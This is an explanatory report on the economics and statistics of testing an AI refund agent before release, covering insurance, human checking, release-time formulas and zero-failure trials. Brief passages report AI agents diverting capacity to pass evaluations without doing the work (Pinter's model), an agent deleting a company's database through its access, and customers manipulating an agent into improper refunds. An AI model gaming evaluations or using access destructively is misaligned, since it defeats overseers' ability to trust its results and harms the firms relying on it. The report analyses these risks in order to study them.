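The third column assesses each type from the standpoint of qualification and is not Allianz's. Much of the visible growth comes from the second type. Investors filed seven AI-related securities class actions in the United States in 2023, 16 in 2025 and 22 in the first eight months of 2026. Fraud belongs to the third type, including the £20 million that the engineering firm Arup lost in 2024 after a deepfake video call deceived an employee. A firm that estimated severity from headline totals would therefore include many losses that testing its own agent could not prevent.

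Another insurer, AXA XL, reached a similar view of the classification problem in September 2026 with the security consultancy S-RM. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes the four scenarios in their joint report: deepfake payment fraud, an AI-related data breach, a defective output that harms a third party, and an outage at a major AI provider. Each involves different insurance policies, though the report does not specify which policy would pay for which loss. AXA XL and S-RM also warn that companies will struggle to reconstruct what happened if they keep no record of prompts, responses and tool calls. The same records would let the refund firm work out how often its system fails after release and how severe those failures are.

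Insurance may cover less of a failure than a firm expects. Many cyber policies assume a security event, such as an intruder breaking in. There may be no intruder when an agent misuses access its owner deliberately gave it, and insurers told Reuters (in Claims Journal) that they were still reviewing how their wording applies. Reuters also found that such risks are hard to price because there is little claims history. Salangsang, a co-founder of Truscott, says a policy with a $5 million limit may pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. The refund firm should assume it will bear the whole loss from its agent's mistaken payments until it has written confirmation that its policy covers them.

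### Checking outputs by hand

A firm can limit its losses by having people check the system's outputs before they take effect. Ahuja (2026) argues in *The Checking Problem* that in regulated firms, this checking determines whether an AI system is worth deploying more than the frequency of errors does. A tool that is right 96% of the time may save nothing if staff have to check every output to find the 4% that are wrong.

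Ahuja tested four models on six kinds of document work from financial services, such as copying terms from fund documents, screening names against a list and reconciling balances. Each model was tested in three versions. The first only did the task. The second also had to cite the passage behind each answer, state its confidence and decline to answer where the document gave no support. The third then reread its own output and corrected it. Ahuja ran each of the 72 resulting configurations three times.

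The study tested 72 configurations against two standards. A configuration met the demonstration standard if it got everything right in one run on one case. The production standard required at least 99% accuracy across all cases and repeats, identical results from identical inputs, citations that appear in the source, and confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones. Of the 72 configurations, 57 met the demonstration standard and 32 met the production standard.

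This result supports wider testing more than it supports Ahuja's thesis. Ahuja acknowledges that 22 of the 25 configurations that passed only the demonstration were not accurate enough. The other three failed only because their results varied between runs. An ordinary accuracy test on more than one case would have ruled out most of the unsuitable tools without measuring how hard they were to check.

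The evidence on checking comes from a second calculation, in which a reviewer starts with the answers the tool is least confident in and stops once no more than 1% of all answers should still be wrong. Ahuja set the stopping point using half the cases and tested it on the other half.

| Version | Share of output to review | Configurations that stayed within 1% error | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
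| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Cites sources and states confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Also rereads its own work | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

Halving the review would save a lot of work, but in three of the 20 configurations, a firm that skipped the more confident half would have let through more errors than it meant to. The confidence scores were weak guides: their usefulness averaged 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is worthless, below Ahuja's own pass mark of 0.70.

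The 100% figure for the plain version comes from a rule that a reviewer without confidence scores must read everything, because they cannot choose what to skip. Under this rule, a person would check every fixed term the models copied from fund documents, even though the models made no errors on them. A firm whose trial had shown an error rate well below 1% could reasonably check a small sample instead. The amount of checking a tool needs therefore depends partly on how often it is wrong.

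The study is also small. Ahuja worked alone, used artificial documents for four of the six tasks and based the pass marks on one practitioner's view of what a regulated firm needs. The calculation treats every reviewed answer as corrected, although real clerks miss some errors. It measures the share of output that people have to check, but not the time or wages this takes, so it cannot show on its own that checking costs more than errors do.

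The refund firm can supply the missing prices. A clerk who earns $40 an hour and takes five minutes over a request costs $3.33 per check, while the agent saves only $2 per request. Suppose the agent's failure rate is 0.5% and a check always catches a failure before it does any damage. Over 100,000 requests a year, the results are:

| What clerks check | Cost of checking | Cost of missed failures | Net result |
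|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 gain |
| Every request | $333,000 | $0 | $133,000 loss |
| A random 49% | $163,000 | $51,000 | $14,000 loss |
| A flagged 5% that contains 80% of the failures | $17,000 | $20,000 | $163,000 gain |

Ahuja's argument holds well here, because checking every request stops every failure but the agent still loses money. A $3.33 check is worth its cost only when the chance of a $200 failure is above about 1.7%. If one mistake cost $20,000, the threshold would be about 0.017%, and checking every request could easily be worthwhile.

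The last row depends on a warning signal that identifies a small share of requests where the failures are concentrated. The firm can check for such a signal before release by recording the agent's confidence and the correct result for each request in the March trial, then counting how many of the failures fell among the 5% of requests where the agent was least confident.

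## Deciding how much testing is worth paying for

Each extra day of testing costs about as much as the day before but usually finds fewer faults, so at some point a firm should stop. Two software reliability researchers, Okumoto and Goel, published a formula for that point in 1980. Several of its assumptions don't hold for AI systems, and a method called value of information suits the refund agent better. Both methods compare expected costs, which is a disputable basis for a decision when losses could be catastrophic or fall on other people.

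### The classical release-time model

Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, restate the model. A program starts with an expected total of *a* faults, and testers find each remaining fault at a rate *b* per day. By day *T* they should have found

m(T) = a(1 − e^(−bT))

Repairing a fault costs c1 before release and c2, a larger sum, afterwards. Testing costs c3 a day. If the program stays in use long enough for users to run into every remaining fault, the total expected cost is

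C(T) = c1 m(T) + c2 [a − m(T)] + c3 T

On day *T*, testers find faults at a rate of ab e^(−bT) a day, and each one they find saves c2 − c1. Testing pays for itself as long as this daily saving exceeds c3. The best release date is therefore the day on which the two are equal:

ab e^(−bT) (c2 − c1) = c3

T* = (1/b) ln[ab(c2 − c1)/c3]

For example, a program might have 100 faults and a detection rate of 0.05 a day. Repairs cost $1,000 before release and $20,000 after, and testing costs $10,000 a day. At the start, testers find five faults a day, which saves $95,000 a day, or 9.5 times the cost of testing. The natural logarithm of 9.5 is 2.25, and dividing by 0.05 gives 45 days of testing.

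| Release after | Faults left | Cost of testing | Cost of repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 100 | $0 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| 45 days | 10.5 | $450,000 | $300,000 | $750,000 |
| 92 days | 1 | $920,000 | $119,000 | $1,039,000 |

The firm should release the program with about ten faults still in it, because finding nine or so of them would take another 47 days and cost more than repairing them later. The logarithm also makes the best release date fairly insensitive to the cost of failure. Raising the cost of a repair after release tenfold, from $20,000 to $200,000, would only about double the testing time, from 45 days to 92.

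Awasthi and Chaudhary note that c3 can include the cost of a late release. If each day's delay also lost the firm $10,000 in sales, the best date would move earlier, to day 31. When ab(c2 − c1) is less than c3, even the first day of testing costs more than it saves, so under the formula it is best not to test.

### Which assumptions fail for AI

*Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (Kumar, Anand and colleagues, 2015) lists the formula's assumptions, including that failures come from faults remaining in the software and that developers immediately look for the cause of each failure in order to remove it. A refund agent that mishandles 0.5% of requests has no countable set of faults, since it may mishandle a request that it settled correctly the day before. Its developers also can't remove a single wrong answer from a trained model. They can rewrite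 the prompt or retrain the model, but this also changes how the agent handles other requests.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, give an example of an unclean repair. They studied an agent that conducts job interviews by voice and video, using 2,611 interviews scored by human reviewers. After an April 2026 update that brought a new voice model and a large rewrite of the prompt, the agent's overall stability score rose by 0.20 standard deviations, but the rate of critical failures, such as lost data or a dropped session, rose by 4.7 percentage points. The comparison covers only two batches of interviews before the update and two after, and a fault in the recording system may account for some of the failures. The scores also moved between updates, when the firm's records listed no change to the live system, so the product did not meet the formula's requirement that it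 stay constant.

Researchers have since relaxed some of these assumptions. Kumar and colleagues describe versions that allow for imperfect repairs and late-delivery penalties. *Software release policies with gain in reliability justifying the costs* adds the risk cost of a failure to the cost of removing errors. These versions still assume a stock of faults that can be found and removed, so they suit the ordinary software around a model better than the model itself. For example, the access token that let an agent delete PocketOS's database was a fault that a tester could have found once and removed for good.

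The formula also assumes that a firm will eventually release its product and only has to choose when, but the refund firm has to decide whether to release its agent at all.

### What a test is worth to the refund firm

A test is worth the improvement it brings to the firm's decision. To calculate this, the firm needs the agent's possible states, the probability of each, and the result of releasing or holding the agent in each state. Suppose the agent is either good, with a failure rate of 0.1%, or bad, with a rate of 2%. The firm estimates a 0.8 probability that the agent is good, based on the supplier's record and the firm's own early trials.

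Over a year of 100,000 requests, the agent saves $200,000 in handling costs. A good agent fails 100 times, which costs $20,000, and a bad one fails 2,000 times, which costs $400,000.

| Policy | If the agent is good (0.8) | If the agent is bad (0.2) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release it untested | $180,000 gain | $200,000 loss | $104,000 |
| Hold it | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Learn the truth, then decide | $180,000 gain | $0 | $144,000 |

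Without a test, the firm should release the agent, because the expected gain is $104,000, compared with zero if it holds the agent back. Perfect knowledge would raise the expected gain by $40,000, since the firm would avoid a $200,000 loss one time in five. No test can be worth more than this. At $50 a case, a test of 1,000 cases would cost $50,000 and lose money on average, however accurate it was. The $50 figure is cautious, since the earlier estimate for the March trial was about $10 a case, excluding the cost of building a copy of the payment system or hiring an outside assessor.

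A real test gives imperfect knowledge. Suppose that the firm runs 200 cases that resemble real requests, and that failures occur independently. A good agent gets through all 200 without a failure with probability 0.999^200, or 81.9%. A bad one does so with probability 0.98^200, or 1.8%. If the firm releases the agent only after a perfect score, the expected result is

0.8 × 0.819 × $180,000 − 0.2 × 0.018 × $200,000 ≈ $117,000

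This is about $13,000 better than releasing the agent untested. If the firm also accepts one failure, the probabilities of release rise to 98.3% for a good agent and 8.9% for a bad one:

0.8 × 0.983 × $180,000 − 0.2 × 0.089 × $200,000 ≈ $138,000

The same 200 cases now add about $34,000. After the $10,000 cost of the test, the firm gains $24,000 under this rule, compared with $3,000 under the stricter one.

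| Failures allowed in 200 cases | Chance of holding a good agent | Chance of releasing a bad agent | Value added, before the cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.1% | 1.8% | $13,000 |
| 1 | 1.7% | 8.9% | $34,000 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 23.5% | $30,000 |
| 3 | Under 0.1% | 43.1% | $23,000 |

Requiring a perfect score is expensive because it causes false holds. A good agent has about an 18% chance of failing at least once in 200 cases, and the firm forgoes $180,000 each time it holds one. Allowing one failure cuts the expected cost of false holds from $26,000 to $2,500 and raises the expected cost of false releases by only $2,900.

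The firm can also work out the rule by calculating the chance that the agent is good after each possible result. A good agent fails exactly once with probability 16.4% and a bad one with probability 7.2%. Since the agent was four times as likely to be good as bad before testing, the chance that it is good after one failure is about 90%, and releasing it has an expected value of $142,000. After two failures the chance falls to 31%, and releasing it would lose about $82,000 on average.

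Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, generalizes this reasoning. The formula compares the probability of the test result if the system is bad with the probability of the same result if the system is good. The system should be released if the ratio of the first to the second is no greater than 1/(L × O), where *L* is the cost of a false release divided by the cost of a false hold, and *O* is the prior odds that the system is bad. For the refund agent, *L* is 1.11 and *O* is 0.25, so the limit is 3.6. One failure gives a ratio of 0.44 and two give 8.9, so the agent can be released with one failure but not with two, as before. Requiring a perfect score would make sense if a false release cost more than about nine times as much as a false hold, but it doesn't at this agent's costs.

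### How many cases to buy

The same calculation shows how large the test should be. The table uses the best pass mark for each size.

| Cases | Failures allowed | Value added | Cost of the test | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | $23,000 | $5,000 | $18,000 |
| 200 | 1 | $34,000 | $10,000 | $24,000 |
| 300 | 2 | $37,000 | $15,000 | $22,000 |
| 500 | 3 | $39,000 | $25,000 | $14,000 |

At $50 a case, testing more than about 200 cases isn't worth the money, because the extra results would make the firm only slightly surer of something it already knows well enough to act on. If each case cost $10, a larger test would be worth paying for.

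The value of testing also depends on how unsure the firm is at the start, and is highest when the firm could easily decide either way. A firm that is 95% sure the agent is good would gain at most $10,000 from perfect knowledge, so it should not spend $10,000 on an imperfect test. If the agent were equally likely to be good or bad, the firm would hold it back without a test, and the 200-case test would add about $79,000 by giving the firm grounds to release a good one.

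These figures assume that a bad agent would run for the whole year. If the firm noticed the failures and withdrew the agent after a month, releasing a bad one would cost about $17,000 instead of $200,000, and knowing for certain beforehand whether the agent was bad would be worth only $3,300. This is the main attraction of a limited release, provided a month's failures do no lasting harm.

A test that cannot change what the firm does is worth nothing. Zhang and Esposito prove this in their model of a deployed agent, where evaluation adds only cost if repairs follow a fixed schedule or there is no capacity to make them. At the company they studied, findings arrived about every two weeks, but the live agent changed only three times in five months. They take this as a sign that repairs were scarcer than information, though bundling changes into a few releases would produce the same pattern.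 The refund firm should therefore budget for repairs as well as the test. If the test reveals what is wrong with a bad agent and a $30,000 repair makes it good, the agent would be worth $150,000 after repair instead of nothing. The most that knowledge could add would then rise from $40,000 to $70,000.

### The cost of delay

Testing also takes time in which a good system could be earning money or preventing harm. If the refund agent will become obsolete on a fixed date, each week spent on the 200-case test costs the firm about $2,650 in expected earnings, so taking nine weeks would cancel the test's whole net gain.

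The best-known argument about delay is in *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), which describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research organisation. In one scenario, self-driving cars go on sale in the US in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver. They improve to about 90% safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all of them and in the near term in most.

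The result assumes that the cars improve faster when more of them are on the road, and that they are safer than human drivers on the day of release. The two scenarios therefore estimate the harm from a false hold but not from a false release, which is the error that testing exists to prevent. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car had reached a given level of safety. Kalra also warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry, and thought the right standard probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and said this did not influence the work.

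Most cars that drive themselves without a human ready to take over are in commercial fleets, not private hands, according to Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. In 2024, 39,345 people died on US roads, about 108 a day. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, make a newer version of the argument against delay, describing continued harm of this kind as a consequence of not introducing new safety technology.

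Delaying any particular car would account for only a small part of that toll, because most people would go on driving as before even if it were released. If automated cars drove 1% of all miles and cut deaths on those miles by 80%, a year's delay would result in about 315 more deaths. That is still a serious loss, and a regulator could weigh it against the lives that a year of further testing might save by revealing a dangerous fault. The number of deaths from delay depends on how soon the cars would enter wide use, so a hold during a small trial would lead to far fewer than one that stops a national rollout.

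### Dividing the budget between common and severe failures

The 200-case test measures ordinary failures, which cost $200 each. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that hostile customers can talk the agent into paying them large refunds they aren't owed, and that this would cost $1 million before anyone stopped it. Repairing the weakness before release would cost $10,000. If each hostile test case had a 20% chance of exposing the weakness, 20 cases would have a 98.8% chance of finding it. They would cost $1,000 and save about $49,000 on average. Raising the number of ordinary cases from 180 to 200 also costs $1,000 but saves only about $900 more.

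The firm should therefore keep moving money to the kind of test where the next case reduces the expected loss most. This usually means buying a few severe cases early, because the first ones are so valuable, but not spending the whole budget on them, because after 20 hostile cases there is little chance left of finding that particular weakness. The 20% chance that a hostile case exposes the weakness is a guess, and the savings depend heavily on it. If the chance were only 1%, 20 cases would save about $9,000, which is still good value for $1,000.

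AI developers face a similar choice when they test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a weapon. In Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, the tests form a ladder of rising severity, and testers record the most severe capability that they detect. This record is a lower bound, because the tests may have missed something worse. The chance of noticing that a system has crossed a danger threshold is

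1 − exp(−R)

where *R* is the total sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the system's true level. If *R* is 1, testers notice 63% of the time, and if they double the sensitivity, 86%. Tests below the threshold contribute nothing to *R*, so a developer could run thousands of them and still miss the crossing.

Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the testing budget between more severe tests and tests close to the current estimate of what systems can do. Tests near that estimate track steady progress, while more severe tests limit how long a sudden jump can go unnoticed. Their result is theoretical, and they concede that the sensitivity of real tests is hard to estimate.

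### Losses that the firm does not bear

The calculations so far include only the firm's own money. Suppose that each refund failure also costs the customer $100 in lost time and bank charges, which the firm never repays. An agent with a failure rate of 0.8% would earn the firm $40,000 a year but lose $40,000 for society, meaning the firm and its customers combined. The break-even failure rate is 1% for the firm and about 0.67% for society. For the good-or-bad agent in the earlier example, perfect knowledge would be worth $40,000 to the firm and $80,000 to society. The firm would therefore buy too little testing even if it calculated its own costs and benefits correctly.

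Competition also affects how much testing is worth paying for. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms. The firms bear the costs of accidents, such as fines and damage to their reputation. Both the provider and the firms can reduce accidents by paying for more safety training, and the provider's training benefits every firm. The model covers training, not testing, but the incentives to pay for either are similar.

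Tsoy finds that the competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise the profits of the whole industry. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. It counts those sales as a gain, although the industry as a whole gains nothing from them. In Tsoy's formulas, each firm's profit is more sensitive to its own costs than the industry's total profit is, by a factor of

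(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ)

where *m* is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five firms and γ at 0.5, the factor is 2.3.

The firms don't necessarily invest too much from the public's point of view. When Tsoy adds the benefit that consumers get from the products, the firms over-invest only if γ²(m − 1) + γ is greater than 2. With five firms and γ at 0.5, that expression equals 1.5, so they invest slightly too little. This measure of welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, which Tsoy adds in an appendix. More safety reduces the harm from each use, but it also makes the products cheaper and so increases their use. Counting the harm raises the best level of investment if safety training can prevent most of it.

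The provider may invest too little in training because it has to bargain with each firm over fees and receives only part of the benefit. In Tsoy's model, moving existing liability from the firms to the provider raises the fees to cover it but changes nothing else. New liability increases investment when training can prevent most of the accidents, but otherwise it can reduce investment by making the business less profitable. In the model, a mandatory minimum safety level never lowers investment, though one that is too strict can drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and identical firms, and excludes catastrophic risks.

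In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, from the Bank for International Settlements, Pinter (2026) models a loss that hits many firms at once. AI agents in the model divert some of their computing capacity to unauthorised purposes, such as passing an evaluation without doing the work it was meant to measure. The more they divert, the more likely such a loss becomes. Each firm's own agents barely affect that probability, so the firm treats it as given and ignores the risk its agents add for everyone else.

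Pinter finds that more spending on verification by every firm does not necessarily make people better off. When all firms verify more, their agents do more useful work, the firms compete for staff and wages rise. Useful work then becomes less profitable, which partly restores the agents' incentive to divert capacity. In the model, a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can raise welfare, but no firm has a reason to make that shift alone. This is a theoretical argument for common rules on testing, but the model does not show how much testing they should require.

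### The case against relying on expected cost

The refund calculation assumed a prior probability of 0.8 that the agent was good. For a new kind of system, there may be no sound basis for such a number, and a firm that wants to release its product can choose a convenient one. But a firm that refuses to name a prior still relies on one, because releasing the agent after one failure in 200 cases makes sense only if the firm already thought the agent was fairly likely to be good. Others can at least challenge a stated prior, and the firm can check whether it would make the same decision with a less favourable one.

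Kaur's formula shows how much the prior matters. Suppose a regulator thinks a false release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator wants to know whether a system causes harm at a given rate or at half that rate, and will approve the system only after a test with no harmful outputs.

| Higher harm rate | Cases needed at even odds | Cases needed if the system is ten times likelier to be safe |
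|---|---|---|
| 1% | 915 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 | 46,049 |

A tenfold change in the prior odds only halves the number of cases needed here, while a harm ten times rarer requires ten times as many. The rarity of the harm is therefore often a bigger obstacle than disagreement over the prior. At $50 a case, the largest test in the table would cost $4.6 million.

Average losses are a less useful guide when a failure could be catastrophic. The refund firm can absorb a bad year and carry on, but a loss that destroys a firm or kills people can't be averaged out over later years. Limited liability also makes the firm's expected loss smaller than the total expected loss. If a system has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 million in damage, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. A firm with $5 million in assets can lose only that much, so its own expected loss is $5,000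 a year.

Expected-cost reasoning can deal with some of this. A regulator can count the full $100 million, give extra weight to very large losses, and account for the fact that a death is irreversible, whereas a firm can lift a hold next month. These corrections still depend on the estimated probability of the catastrophe, and an estimate of 0.1% may easily be wrong by a factor of ten. In the refund example, such an error might change the best size of the test. Here, if the true probability were ten times higher, the expected loss would rise from $100,000 to $1 million a year, which could make an apparently profitable release a very bad one.

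The objection from consent is that a total can look good even when the losses fall on people who never agreed to the risk and don't benefit from it. For example, a person whose card details leak does not share in the refund firm's savings. Compensating these people can meet the objection if they lose money, but not if they die.

The best reply is that holding a system back can also harm people who never agreed to it. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that airbags had caused 320 deaths in the United States by January 2009, and that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives between 1975 and 2017. If safety devices had been banned whenever they could kill someone, tens of thousands more people would have died. The lives saved were a reason to keep airbags in cars, but they didn't excuse harm that a manufacturer could have prevented. Early airbags were dangerous to people who sat too close or in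 the wrong position, and later designs reduced that risk.

### A fixed ceiling on risk

The alternative is to limit risk regardless of the benefit. Release-time research has long included a version of this, in which the firm minimises cost subject to a required level of reliability. Kumar and colleagues use 95% as their example. Suppose the 100-fault program must have at least a 95% chance of running for its first day without a failure. At the cheapest release date, day 45, that chance is only about 60%, so the firm would have to test until day 91, at an extra cost of about $281,000. Whoever sets the requirement can use this calculation to see its cost, but not to determine whether it is justified.

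*EnterpriseVal* (2026), a framework for judging generative AI in companies, applies ceilings to several measures at once. Before anyone sees the results, the business owner, the model's owner and the risk department agree on two thresholds for each measure. A system that misses the outer threshold on any measure fails. One that meets every inner threshold can expand without further controls. If a system falls in between, the firm may deploy it with extra review or a narrower scope, but must commit to a date for reaching the inner threshold. The decision uses the unfavourable end of each measure's confidence interval, the range of values consistent with the test results. If that range extends beyond both thresholds, the firm tests more cases before deciding.

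The framework lets good results on one measure make up for failure on another when ranking models, but not when deciding whether a bank may rely on a system. By contrast, *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) gives each measure a weight and compares the expected losses from launching a change and from rolling it back. A firm can protect one measure by giving it a very large weight, but this is weaker than a ceiling because a large enough gain elsewhere can still outweigh a loss on that measure. With a heavy weight on privacy, the refund agent could still be released if it saved enough money to offset its leaks. A ceiling on leaks would stop the release if the agent exceeded it, whatever the savings.

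Ceilings ignore the cost of false holds, and someone still has to choose the number. A limit on the failure rate alone also allows total harm to grow without limit as use grows. The firm should therefore either cap the expected harm over a period or lower the permitted failure rate as use grows.

Setting a limit on harm also requires data that may not exist. Bova and colleagues describe a proposal by Koessler and colleagues for risk thresholds, under which a developer would estimate the harm a system may cause and treat anything above a set level as intolerable. Bova and colleagues consider this hard to adopt now because there is too little data on harm, so they use capability thresholds instead. These are easier to test, but they limit harm only indirectly, since a system may rarely do the dangerous things it is capable of.

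Expected cost works best for failures that are frequent, affordable and possible to compensate, because the firm can measure them and a strict limit would mostly hold back systems that should be deployed. A ceiling is better for deaths, irreversible damage and losses larger than the firm could pay. Within the ceiling, the firm can still use the value of information to decide how much more to test.

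If verifying a maximum failure rate would take tens of thousands of test cases, limiting the damage from failures may be much cheaper. The refund firm could have its payment system refuse any refund above $500 and stop all refunds after $20,000 in a day, whatever the agent requests. Wrong refunds could then cost at most $20,000 a day, and the firm could test both limits in an afternoon.

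## Showing by repeated trials that failures are rare enough

A cap on payments limits how much a bad agent can cost the refund firm, but the firm still needs to know whether its agent fails on fewer than 1% of requests. The most direct way to find out is to run the agent on many requests and count the failures. The number of runs needed depends mainly on how rare the failures have to be, and if they have to be extremely rare, no practical number of runs is enough.

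### The zero-failure rule

Suppose an agent fails on a share *p* of requests, and that each request is an independent trial, meaning that one result doesn't change the chances of the next. The agent then handles *n* requests in a row correctly with probability (1 − p)^n. To show that the failure rate is below *p*, the firm chooses *n* so large that an agent as bad as *p* would almost certainly have failed at least once. The usual standard is 95% confidence, which allows such an agent a 5% chance of a clean run:

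(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Cost at $10 a case |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | $3,000 |
| One in a thousand | 2,995 | $30,000 |
| One in ten thousand | 29,956 | $300,000 |
| One in a million | About 3 million | $30 million |

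According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), "95% confidence" means that if the failure rate were above the limit, a clean run of this length would happen at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that an agent with a clean run has a 95% chance of being below the limit. Suppose 100 agents take the 299-case test, and 90 of them have a failure rate of 1% while the other 10 have a rate of 0.1%. Four or five of the worse agents will pass by luck, along with about seven of the better ones, so more than a third of the agents that pass have a failure rate of 1%. Testers who knew beforehand how many agents were good could work out the chance that a passing agent is good, and strong prior evidence can also reduce the number of trials needed.

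### How often a good system fails the test

Like any rule that demands a perfect score, the zero-failure rule causes many false holds. Suppose a system must fail less than once in a million trials, and it fails only once in ten million. Over 3 million trials it will average 0.3 failures, and its chance of having none is e^(−0.3), or 74%. The test therefore rejects it about a quarter of the time, even though it is ten times better than the limit. A system twice as good as the limit fails the test 78% of the time.

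Allowing a few failures reduces this problem but takes more trials to reach the same confidence. The table shows this for the refund firm's 1% limit.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of rejecting an agent with a 0.1% failure rate | Chance of rejecting one with a 0.5% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 26% | 78% |
| 1 | 473 | 8% | 68% |
| 2 | 628 | 3% | 61% |
| 3 | 773 | 1% | 54% |

An agent with a 0.5% failure rate would earn the firm $100,000 a year, yet it would probably fail any one of the tests in the table. The plan with the lowest expected cost was to test 200 cases and allow one failure. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% would pass that test 40% of the time, which the firm can accept because such an agent breaks even. The 95% standard does not account for these costs, so it makes more sense where a false release would be much worse than a false hold.

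### Failures too rare to count

Engineers met the limits of this arithmetic in aviation, where the best-known requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that nobody can show by testing that a system meets this requirement. They consider the number itself reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

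In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long such a test would take for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails once every 10 billion hours on average.

| Copies on test | Expected time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
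| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate, so a proper test would take longer. Butler and Finelli also checked whether testers could save time by tracking how the failure rate falls as programmers remove faults and then extrapolating. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

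Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as results come in. If the observer starts with no useful knowledge and sees *t₀* hours without a failure, the chance that the system will run for another *t* hours without one is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only a 0.1% chance of running a million. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion failure-free hours of testing first. A claim to that level of reliability after much less testing rests almost entirely on prior belief.

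They add that the only way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the system for a long time again. If the refund agent fails on request 250 and its developers rewrite the prompt, the 249 earlier successes came from a different agent. The firm should restart the count from zero, preferably with new requests.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. If the car's death rate equaled the human rate, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, with about 96 deaths expected over that distance.

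Road testing with the same fleet could support a claim about injuries much sooner than one about deaths, because injuries are more common. Drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and ruling out a rate that high would take about 4 million miles without an injury, which the fleet could drive in a little over two months. A large commercial fleet would drive 275 million miles faster than 100 test cars, but the public would already be exposed to the risk.

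These driving figures depend on the cars staying the same throughout. Zhao and colleagues point out that companies update their cars while road testing continues, so miles driven by an old version may be weak evidence about the new one. They accept a constant failure rate as a first approximation in some cases, for example if a simple safety subsystem that never changes prevents most accidents.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception to their pessimism, for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but that testers can run quickly. If it received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testing it to the same standard would take 16 days. The exception didn't help with the flight controls they had in mind, which receive about ten inputs a second, but it is much more relevant to office software. The refund firm could run a year's requests in a few days on parallel copies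 of its agent, though its main constraint is still the cost of writing and grading the cases. Butler and Finelli also note that checking an answer can take much longer than producing it.

### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

A test of fixed size wastes money when the result becomes clear early. If an agent fails on five of its first 20 requests, running the other 279 will not rescue it. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a sequential test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The tester names an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one, then keeps a running score. Each result changes the score by

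ln(probability of the result at the unacceptable rate / its probability at the acceptable rate)

The agent passes if the score falls to a lower limit and fails if it rises to an upper one. Otherwise the test goes on.

For the refund agent, suppose the acceptable failure rate is 0.1%, the unacceptable rate is 1%, and the chance of each kind of error is about 5%. Each success then lowers the score by 0.009, each failure raises it by 2.3, and the limits are −2.94 and 2.94. The agent passes after 326 requests without a failure, or after 581 with one. It fails the test if it makes two mistakes in the first 185 requests or three in the first 440. A fixed test with error chances this low needs 628 requests. The sequential test needs on average about 410 if the agent's failure rate is 0.1% and about 250 if it is 1%. Even with early stopping, showing that failures are rare enough takes at least 326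 requests.

The firm has to set the limits before it starts testing. If it checks the results as they arrive and stops whenever they look good, it will approve too many bad agents. Repeating a failed test has the same effect. An agent with a failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 299-case test, but if its developers make a trivial change after each failure and try again, it has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

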